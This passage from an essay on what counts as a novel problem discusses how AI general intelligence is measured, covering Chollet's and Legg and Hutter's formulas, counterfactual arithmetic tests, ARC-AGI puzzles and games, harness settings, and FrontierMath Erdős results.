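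An examiner should also ask for more than one use of the concept, and include cases where misunderstandings, whether typical of people or less familiar, would lead to the wrong answer. An examiner who gives only examples should accept any rule that fits them, or add examples until only the intended rule is plausible. People can meet this standard for many concepts, though not for every one they can define. The evidence so far suggests that language models meet it less consistently than their scores on ordinary tests imply. To find out whether they also meet it less consistently than people do, researchers would have to give people the same sets of tests, including the five in *PotARCin*.

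## What makes a problem new

In base nine, 47 + 35 = 83. The digits run from 0 to 8, so "10" stands for nine, and "47" stands for four nines plus seven, or forty-three. In the units column, 7 and 5 make twelve, which is one nine plus three, so we write 3 and carry 1. The nines column gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

Whether this sum is a novel problem depends on who is doing it. Someone who has only ever used base ten would get 82 by her usual procedure. If a friend explains what the digits mean in base nine, she has to notice that carrying at ten was only one possible choice and rebuild the procedure around nine. The problem is only mildly novel for her, since most of the old procedure still works, and sums like it will be routine by her twentieth.

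Her neighbour drilled base-nine addition for years at school. He may never have seen 47 + 35 before, but it isn't a novel problem for him, because he only has to repeat a practised procedure, which he might not even understand. If someone asked him in which base 25 + 34 makes 62, he would have to think, assuming he had never worked backwards from a sum to its base. (The answer is base seven, because 5 and 4 make nine, which is one seven and two.) So the same concept can give one person both familiar and new problems.

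It is harder to tell whether a sum is new to a language model trained on sums in both bases. Its training data may include this exact sum, thousands like it, or only a handful, and often nobody knows which. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used models' mistakes to infer something about their training. They gave GPT-4 and three other models familiar tasks with altered rules, such as chess with the knights and bishops swapped and two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Accuracy was consistently lower than under the usual rules, and in arithmetic it sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 could usually answer a simple question about the altered rule, such as which number comes next in base nine, so it had not just ignored the instructions.

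All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ten. How often a base appears in text apparently mattered more than how much it differs from base ten. We would expect this if a problem's novelty depends on the solver's history. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they expected people to cope with the altered rules given enough time. Most of the models' scores were better than chance, and models that did well under the usual rules tended to do well under the altered ones, so the researchers did not conclude that the models were merely reciting.

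Those models are now several generations old, and Wu and colleagues published their test items. Other researchers have since built similar collections. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes arithmetic in the same bases, and *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) uses 472 mathematics problems rewritten with new rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. Each published collection may make altered arithmetic more familiar to the next generation of models, so a model that adds correctly in base nine today may, like the neighbour, already be familiar with the task.

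### New to the system and to its makers

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) grades systems by their generalization, meaning how far they can go beyond the situations they have already met. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game does not generalize, because nothing about the game is uncertain for it.

The lowest real grade is local generalization, in which a system handles new cases of a task it knows. For example, a system trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs can sort new ones. Broad generalization covers a whole family of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers could not have foreseen. One of Chollet's examples is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks, in a wide range of fields, that share only abstract features with anything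 the system has encountered. In 2019 Chollet thought only humans, and possibly some other animals, had reached this grade.

The neighbour needs only local generalization to add in base nine. The criterion requires something much closer to extreme generalization, since a general intelligence has to grasp new concepts in many fields. But these grades of generalization have no sharp boundaries. Whether base-nine addition is a new case of a known task or a different task in the same family depends on how finely we divide arithmetic.

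Chollet also wants test tasks to be unknown to a system's developers as well as to the system itself. Suppose a programmer writes an addition program that lets the user set the base, but never runs it in base nine. The first time someone does, it gives the correct answer. The situation is new to the program, but the programmer foresaw it and worked out how to handle it. Chollet gives a real example from the 1960s, Thomas Evans's program ANALOGY, which solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. He thinks that when developers know what kind of puzzle to expect, they can solve it in the abstract themselves and put the solution into the program.

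One way to meet this demand is to keep details of the test secret. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) describes a test of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, won't name the game, so that developers cannot easily prepare for it. It also withholds the positions and the models' answers, so outsiders cannot judge how unusual the puzzles are. Secrecy doesn't affect what is already in a model's training data, which may include a great deal about a well-known game.

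Chollet's requirement is hard to apply to language models because everyone who wrote their training text contributed to their development. For example, someone who explained base nine on a forum in 2015 did part of the work for a later model, and the company that trained the model may not know the explanation exists. People also inherit solutions from their teachers and ancestors. But Chollet points out that people today cope with situations no human faced during our evolution, so they meet both the stricter and the looser standard.

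### Nothing can be new in every respect

Problems that have nothing in common with anything the solver has met would make a poor test of how it handles novelty, because no solver could be good at them. Suppose a learner is told which of the numbers from 1 to 9 belong to some category, and has to say whether 10 belongs too. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible categories of the numbers from 1 to 10. They form 512 pairs, and the two categories in each pair are the same for 1 to 9 and differ only on 10. Whatever method the learner uses, she will be right about one category in each pair and wrong about the other, so over all the categories she scores exactly 50 per cent, as she could expect to by tossing a coin.

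In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved related results about search and optimisation, known as the "no free lunch" theorems. Pfister and Jud (2025) explain in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* that every method has the same average performance over all possible optimisation problems. If one method beats another on some problems, it must do worse on average on the rest.

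Pfister and Jud argue that these theorems do not rule out general intelligence, because intelligence is only useful in worlds with some regularities, and one method can be better than another at the problems that arise in those worlds. The theorems give equal weight to every possible problem, and most possible problems have no pattern. A learner who expects simple patterns will do badly on some of the patternless problems, but will rarely face them.

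The more regularity a learner assumes, the faster it learns when the assumptions hold and the worse it does when they fail. Lake and colleagues' model could learn a letter from one example because it was built on the assumption that people draw letters with pen strokes, which would be useless for learning bird calls. Any problem that a solver can be good at therefore has something in common with its past experience or its built-in assumptions, so an examiner who calls a problem new needs to say which part of it is new.

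### Leaked answers and familiar genres

Most simply, a problem stops being new when its answer leaks. If a test item appears online with its solution, a model trained afterwards may recall the answer instead of working it out. Changing the details can reveal such recall, since a solver that gets 47 + 35 right in base nine but 46 + 35 wrong was probably not adding. *HardcoreLogic*, a test cited in *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), turns familiar logic puzzles into unusual variants and reports large drops in performance on them. A drop does not prove that a model memorised the originals, because the variants may be harder.

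Training on the same genre is more difficult to detect, because it can happen without any test item leaking. A model that has practised on hundreds of puzzle games may find the next one easy even though its rules are new. Evidence about this comes from *Witness*, a collection of games in which a model draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal. Hidden rules determine which paths are allowed. When a path breaks a rule, the game highlights the cells where the error occurred, and the model has to work out the rule from these clues. Ning and colleagues keep 17 of the games private.

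In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a better-known test built from games with unstated rules, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). That was nearly four times the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5's lead was much smaller on the private *Witness* games, where it scored 30.6 in results published in September, against 23.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.8 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. A model scores higher on the *Witness* games if it solves each game's first five levels in fewer moves relative to people who also did not know the rules.

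An earlier round of *Witness* tests had suggested that the reason might be training on data from the same genre. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said this pattern fits such training. The format of ARC-AGI-3 was public while Anthropic was developing Opus 5, so the company could have prepared for it, but *Witness* cannot show what data Anthropic used.

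Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, objected that a poor result on one unusual game might be an exception. Opus 4.8 had beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on *Witness* overall, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

The September results suggest another possible explanation, that some of Opus 5's leap on ARC-AGI-3 reflects an ability to read raw grids and keep track of a game without help. ARC-AGI-3 shows a model the raw grid, whereas Ning and colleagues' harness, the software that connects the model to the game, describes the board in text and keeps notes for the model. When they replaced the text description with the raw grid, Opus 5 still scored 30.3, but Opus 4.8 fell from 22.8 to 11.0. With a minimal harness resembling the one for ARC-AGI-3, the scores were 11.3 and 3.3. Opus 5's score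 was therefore about a third higher than Opus 4.8's with the most help, and more than three times as high with the least. Genre training could still be how Opus 5 acquired this ability.

Ning and colleagues also separated finding a rule from following it. On eight other games, Opus 5's score rose from 59.9 to 97.8 when they told it the rules, but only to 63.6 when they gave it general advice of the same length. Nearly all of Opus 5's difficulty with these games was therefore in discovering the rules. Models from 2023 often failed even when told an altered rule, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differ and half of the eight games use rules from a published video game. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, improved only from 8.0 to 10.1 when told the rules, so it also had trouble following them.

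Ning and colleagues tested the effect of genre training by training the smaller model on 22 public games that shared no rules with the private ones. Its score on the private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it solved 122 of 1,700 levels instead of 67. It also gained an average of 4.1 points on four tests of other kinds, with the clearest improvements in deciphering codes and choosing informative experiments. So practice in a genre can make new rules easier to find, and some of what the model learns is useful elsewhere. Such practice is a legitimate way to learn, but a score obtained after it may overstate how well the model would do in a genre it has not practised.

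### A century of practice

Something similar seems to have happened to people. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s, test-takers see a pattern of shapes with one piece missing and choose which of several pieces completes it. Psychologists valued the test because it appeared to require very little schooling. In 1987 the political scientist James Flynn published results showing that intelligence test scores had risen sharply in 14 countries. Dutch conscripts' scores on a version of Raven's test had risen by about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. Gains were generally larger on tests of this kind than on tests of vocabulary and general knowledge, although learning should affect vocabulary more.

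This rise, now known as the Flynn effect, was much too fast for genetic change to explain. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of 20 points means that about a quarter of the young men of 1982 did as well as the top 2 per cent had in 1952. Flynn saw no sign of the surge in discovery that so many highly intelligent people should have produced, so he concluded that the tests could not be measuring intelligence directly.

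Flynn later suggested that modern schooling and work had taught people to sort things by abstract features and to reason about hypothetical cases. Someone who has spent years with diagrams and tables will find a page of shapes less strange than a farmer's child in 1900 would have, even if neither has seen that particular puzzle. If Flynn was right, whole societies have been practising for this kind of puzzle. Other researchers point to better nutrition and health, which may have improved reasoning itself. Both explanations could be true, and a habit of abstraction that helps with many kinds of problem would be a real gain in the capacity the criterion describes.

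Under Flynn's explanation, the test is still useful for comparing classmates, who have had roughly the same practice, but it is unreliable for comparing people with very different histories. Even if nobody taking the test has seen an item before, it can be newer to some of them than to others.

### Problems that nobody had solved

An open question in mathematics has no published answer to leak into a model's training data. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats results like this one as proof that AI can contribute significantly to mathematical research. But announcements alone do not give a success rate, because companies seldom say how many problems their models failed to solve.

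Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how five AI models performed on 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose these from the 652 still unsolved as ones he considered both important and difficult. Each model had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. After further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra's total rose to five, at a cost of more than $220,000.

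*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that someone had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. These solutions show that more of the problems could be solved, but they don't add to the controlled count.

The five proofs from Epoch AI's own attempts are very unlikely to contain errors. A model had to write each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a separate program then checked every step. The check does not show that the Lean version of a problem matches what Erdős meant. Contributors to an existing library had written 50 of the 68 versions, and AI wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model might find a proof but be unable to write it in Lean within the budget. The argument against the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in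 ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

A solver cannot recall the answer to an open problem, unless an old solution has gone unnoticed. It might still solve the problem by repeating a practised procedure. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, say that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only a straightforward change to a well-known technique. Bloom tried to exclude such problems from the 68, but he and Adamczewski warn that even a famous problem may be solvable with a small change that everybody had missed.

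One of Astra's five proofs shows that an open problem can be solved with few new techniques. It settles a conjecture that Erdős and Vera Sós made in 1962 about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture says that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points.

Suppose that a graph with n points and m lines lacks one of these trees. Take every possible order of its points, of which there are n!, and count how often a line joins the first point to a later one. The total over all the orders is exactly 2m(n − 1)!. A second argument shows that if the tree is missing, the total can be at most (k − 2)n!. Therefore

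2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, and so m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

A graph with more lines than this must contain the tree.

Mathematicians have long known about graphs and orderings, and counting one thing in two ways is a standard method. The new part was seeing that this particular total was worth counting. That may meet the weaker standard for new concepts, which requires only that the solver has not put the parts together before. It seems that mathematicians in 1962 could have expressed every concept the proof needs.

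It could also be the product of a long search. Pfister and Jud argue that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, solved grid puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations. They point out that this works only when a solver can test its guesses before answering, as it can on the example grids. Lean gives a model a similar way to test a proof. But if each step of a 50-step proof offered only ten choices, there would be 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, too many to try blindly. A solver needs some way to find promising steps, and grasping a useful concept is one, as it was for the woman with the three odd primes.

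Repeated attempts provide some evidence that Astra's success was not just a lucky guess. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, and on a first inspection Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments for each. It is less clear what concepts lay behind Astra's solutions. Its solution to a third problem, which Erdős had worked on since 1931, used tables of fractions. Bloom found it more natural to rewrite the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. We can't tell from the proof whether Astra had anything like that idea.

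Researchers could test whether a model can reuse the idea behind a proof. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom thinks a single insight might settle all seven, although he would be surprised if it did. Once a model has solved one, researchers could show it that proof and see whether it does better on the other six than it does after reading an unrelated proof of the same length.

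## How the capacity is measured

Suppose two programs add in base nine without mistakes and behave identically in every other situation. Program A went through its lessons once, but program B had to go through the same lessons four times. Of the two best-known formal measures of intelligence, Legg and Hutter's ranks the programs equally, while Chollet's ranks A higher.

### Reward across all environments

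Legg and Hutter define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a marked arithmetic test. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so simpler environments get more weight. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth.

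Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent with expected rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.6. Programs A and B behave alike, so they would collect the same rewards and get the same score, however many environments we added. B's extra lessons took place before the measurement began, and the formula doesn't include them.

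The formula does reward learning that happens inside an environment. If we tested both programs before their lessons and rewarded each correct sum, A would start earning rewards sooner and score higher.

### Skill relative to training

Chollet thinks a measure should take past training into account. Like Wang, he holds that skill is good evidence of learning ability in people but not in machines. A machine's makers can give it any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

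With some of the subscripts left out, his formula is

I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

The tasks T come from a range the examiner has chosen. For each task, θ is the skill level the system has to reach, and ω is a weight for how much the examiner values that skill. C is a curriculum, a course of training that gets the system to θ, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers all such curricula. The remaining terms are generalization difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E). Chollet measures all three as fractions of the length of the solution, the shortest program that reaches θ.

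Generalization difficulty is the fraction of the solution that the training leaves unexplained. Suppose a boy is taught only which numbers from 3 to 8 are prime. The simplest rule that fits these examples is that a number is prime if it is odd, and he would need more information to turn that rule into the correct one. The more information he would need, the harder it is to generalize from those lessons.

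Priors are the fraction of the solution the system already has at the start. Experience is the useful information it receives during training. Information counts as useful only if it is relevant to the solution and the system does not already have it, so a lesson the system failed to learn counts again when repeated.

Now suppose the solution for base-nine addition is 1,000 bits long, and the simplest rule that fits the lessons leaves 500 of them unexplained. Then GD is 0.5 for both programs. Each program starts with 400 of the bits, so P is 0.4. A takes in the other 600 from a single run through the lessons, so its E is 0.6. B absorbs less each time. Its four runs contain 600, 500, 300 and 200 bits that it still lacks, which makes 1,600 in total and an E of 1.6. If ω × θ is 1 and each program has only one possible curriculum, the scores are

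A: 0.5 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.5

B: 0.5 / (0.4 + 1.6) = 0.25

On this measure, A is twice as intelligent as B at this task, although Legg and Hutter's formula gives them the same score. Building more knowledge into B would not have raised its score much. A third program that started with 900 of the bits and learned the last 100 in one run would appear to learn very quickly, but its score on this measure would be 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.1), the same as A's.

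Chollet's measure is closer to the criterion because it counts a system's ability to go beyond what it was taught. Legg and Hutter's is more useful to someone who only wants to know how well a finished system will perform.

### Why nobody can compute either measure

Both formulas depend on the length of a shortest program, which no general method can find. Suppose a program could compute this length for any string of digits. We could then write a second program that uses the first to check all strings in order and prints the first string whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. The second program, including the first, might be only a few thousand bits long. But no program that short can print that string, which is a contradiction.

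Researchers can still find an upper limit on K. If they write a 500-bit program for an environment, they know that its K is at most 500, but they can't in general rule out a shorter program. K also depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the shortest program of all might produce an environment that rewards doing nothing, and an idle agent would score well on Legg and Hutter's measure.

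Legg and Hutter's sum has infinitely many terms, but an examiner can estimate it by testing an agent in environments generated by a random sample of short programs. Chollet's formula is harder to estimate for a large AI model. An examiner would need to know how much of each solution the model contained before training, and how much useful information there was in the trillions of words it was trained on.

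### Grid puzzles

As a practical alternative, Chollet designed a test in which some of these quantities vary as little as possible. The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, appeared in 2019 and consists of coloured-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC, with at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours.

The puzzles are supposed to need only knowledge that nearly everyone acquires in early childhood, for example that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another. This keeps the relevant prior knowledge of people and machines roughly equal. A puzzle usually has two to six examples, which limits the solver's experience with it. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles private, so a solver should have to generalize. The score is the share of puzzles solved, with no adjustment for prior knowledge or experience.

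The results show how hand-written operations and further training can produce skill in a test of this kind. According to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, the best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by trying combinations of operations that its programmers had written by hand. In 2024, entries that continued to train on each puzzle during the test reached 53.5 per cent. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version. By July 2026, ARC Prize had measured Claude Opus 5 at 97.5 per cent on the first version and 90.4 per cent on the second.

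*ARC-AGI-3* argues that training, deliberate or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles explains some of this progress. In one case, testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits without mentioning the test or what the digits stood for, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the color code used in ARC puzzles. This shows that the model's training data included such puzzles, but not that they account for its score.

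A result from September 2026 looks like a real case of systems with equal skill but unequal training. Cognizant reports in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) that a model with 75 million parameters solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with two attempts at each. The model was trained from scratch on ARC data, and training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. Cognizant says its score matches those of language models with billions of parameters or more.

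The small model is not necessarily more intelligent than a large language model by Chollet's measure. His formula counts only experience relevant to the task, and most of a large language model's training text has nothing to do with coloured grids. The small model's designers also built the grids' two-dimensional layout into it, which adds to its priors. It solved only about 17 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so a measure that averaged over more tasks might well rank it lower.

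### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles of the first two versions with 135 simple computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The earlier puzzles came with examples, but here the player has to act to find out how the game works.

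The games avoid words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another, and they checked this in a way that resembles the theory. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs placed end to end. The designers also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except in the introductory levels.

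Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games rests on this threshold, so it does not mean that a typical person solves them all. The median successful attempt took about eight minutes.

Twenty-five of the games are public. Two sets of 55 are private, one for testing commercial models over the internet and the other for a competition. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones, so public and private scores are not comparable.

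### The scoring rule

A player's score for a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. If h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the player took, then

level score = (h / a)²

For each level, the people who completed it are ranked by how few actions they needed, and the baseline is the number of actions taken by the person at or just above the middle. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 10 scores 100 per cent, one that needs 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 40 scores about 6 per cent. A model that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 100 per cent on a level, but the score is capped so that one lucky shortcut doesn't dominate the result.

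Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, their weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose the baselines for the first three levels are 10, 20 and 30 actions, and a model takes 10, 40 and 120 before getting stuck on the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 = 11.25 per cent

Without the squaring, it would have scored about 18 per cent. The designers square the ratio of human actions to model actions to separate players who work out the rules from players who try everything. To save money, they stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that needed 100 actions where people need 10 would earn 1 per cent by the formula, but an official run would stop it after 50 actions, before it finished the level.

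The rule is demanding for people too. Someone who takes 1.4 times as many actions as the baseline scores about 51 per cent, and someone who gives up early misses the levels that count most. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. Alberto's newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts reliable human performance above 90 per cent but does not explain how he reached that figure.

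*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, which is only partly right. Counting actions measures how much experience a player needs within the game, but not what it learned before the game began. Programs A and B would tie on this test if they now played alike, just as they tie on Legg and Hutter's measure. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would also tie with one that had not, if they played alike. The test doesn't count thinking either, so a model may reason between moves for as long as its makers can afford.

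### Six months of results

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, no leading model reached 1 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the highest launch score as 0.37 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The baseline was then the second-best human player. An April revision of the technical report adopted the easier baseline described above and put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50 per cent. Alberto reports 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, after which scores began to climb quickly.

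| Date | Best new result on the private games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (revised figure) | 0.5% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder reports that the model translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which testers had not seen a model do before. Training on games of the same genre may also have helped it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

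The two Astra scores come from the same model playing the same games. The gap between them is mostly due to the harness, which connects the model to the games and manages its memory. NVIDIA says its own harness, AVO, produced an even larger gain, raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent.

### The case for a plain harness

ARC Prize first tested models with almost no harness. It told every model, in the same short prompt, that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. The models had no tools, and the text of each reply carried over to the next turn.

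*ARC-AGI-3* defends testing models without task-specific harnesses by comparing a model to a person who takes a test for the first time, with no strategy briefing or special equipment. If a programmer studies the games and writes a harness to suit them, the score partly measures the programmer's intelligence. A general intelligence should not need such help with each new kind of task.

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on games a harness was built for does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Its main evidence is an experiment with harnesses that researchers had built for a few public games. One, from Duke University, let a model write Python code to search its own record of the game. On a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

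The experiment shows that the same harness can be decisive in one game and have no effect in another, but it is less clear that familiarity is the reason. Both the report and The Decoder treat TR87 as the known game, yet it is not among the three games that the report lists as the researchers' targets. If the researchers had never seen TR87, their harness worked on one new game and failed on another. The report gives individual scores for only these two games, so we can't tell which result was more common.

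Results on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* fit the foundation's argument better. To show what hand-built help can do, the foundation put as much human knowledge as possible into one harness, which scored 95.3 per cent on the public games. It also adapted OpenClaw, a harness that has memory and can run code, which scored 5.2 per cent. The two entries may not have used the same model, so the comparison is rough.

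### The case for the model's own memory

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders argue that the official harness denied GPT-5.6 Sol access to its earlier reasoning, which it normally has. The model reasons privately before each reply, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI did not ask for hints about the games.

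The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 grids. Some levels take people about 50 actions. On a long level, the model could therefore lose the record of its first experiments before it had finished.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarised a conversation that had grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official harness. OpenAI points out that it trains its models with these settings and uses them in its products.

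Sol's 38.3 per cent came from the easier public games, so some readers were wrong to rank it above Opus 5, which scored 30.2. Sol's rise from 13.3 to 38.3 is still good evidence that the official harness limited its performance, because both runs used the same model and games.

### Which memory and tools belong to the system

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses designed for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings if the company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when different companies' models run with different settings, but considered this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

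He draws the line in roughly the right place. If we tested a woman's intelligence by erasing her thoughts after every move, her low score would be a poor measure of her ability to learn a game, because that ability includes remembering what she has worked out. But if a friend told her that the blue squares are doors, the friend would have grasped the concept for her. By this standard, retained reasoning and compaction belong to the system we are judging, because they contain nothing about any particular game.

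Whether to allow tools is harder to decide. The human testers had no notebook or computer, so a model that can write and run code has an advantage over them. But the model has to decide what code to write, and if nobody has told it how the games work, it has to come up with the idea behind the code itself. An examiner who wants to know what a system can do should allow such tools, but to compare it with people, she should either remove them or give them to the people as well.

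The parity problem did affect how people reported Astra's result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had recommended. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent in the adapter with Sol's 7.8 per cent in the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, both in the standard harness.

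The two Astra scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the adapter. At "max", it scored 62.7 and 98.6 per cent. The adapter runs were also cheaper. The one that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, while the Standard run that scored 62.7 per cent cost $26,000.

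More surprisingly, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". If the model did no private reasoning in those runs, the adapter had none to preserve, so most of the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps a fuller record of the game and the model's own replies. We won't know how much each of the adapter's features contributes until someone tests them separately.

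TNW concludes that an assembled system scored the 99.9 per cent, whereas the product on sale is a model. But TNW notes that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. A customer who turns them on gets the same combination that ARC Prize tested. The score applies to Astra with that memory, and Astra without it should score closer to the lower figure.

### What ARC Prize infers from a high score

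ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had said in advance that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human action efficiency on private games it had not seen before. Astra has essentially done this in the adapter, and OpenAI presented the result as a sign that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize disagreed. TNW quotes it as "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was still lacking.

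The foundation had described its approach before Astra existed, though this may look like moving the goalposts. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the tests measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and that each version will need a successor as the gap changes. A model scores low when it cannot learn something that people can learn easily. If it scores high, that particular gap has closed, but the model may still have others. The games take minutes, involve no language and give clear signals of success, whereas "any skill a human can" includes running a school and treating the sick.

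ARC Prize credits Astra with exceeding the human baseline in action efficiency and with building compact models of unfamiliar games. The second bears more directly on the criterion, because a system that writes down a rule it has just discovered and then uses it to plan has at least formed a new concept and applied it. An examiner would still want to check that the written rule guided the system's moves, since a right answer can come from an unintended rule.

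OpenAI's experiment also makes low scores weaker evidence of poor ability. In the spring, ARC Prize took the results below 1 per cent as evidence that models were poor at exploring, revising hypotheses and planning. It had concluded from the Duke harness that the test's format was not what limited them. But a good part of Sol's difficulty arose because the harness had discarded its memory. Nobody has reported rerunning the March models with their reasoning retained, so it remains uncertain how much of their failure reflected a lack of ability.

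## Whether every general intelligence must have the capacity

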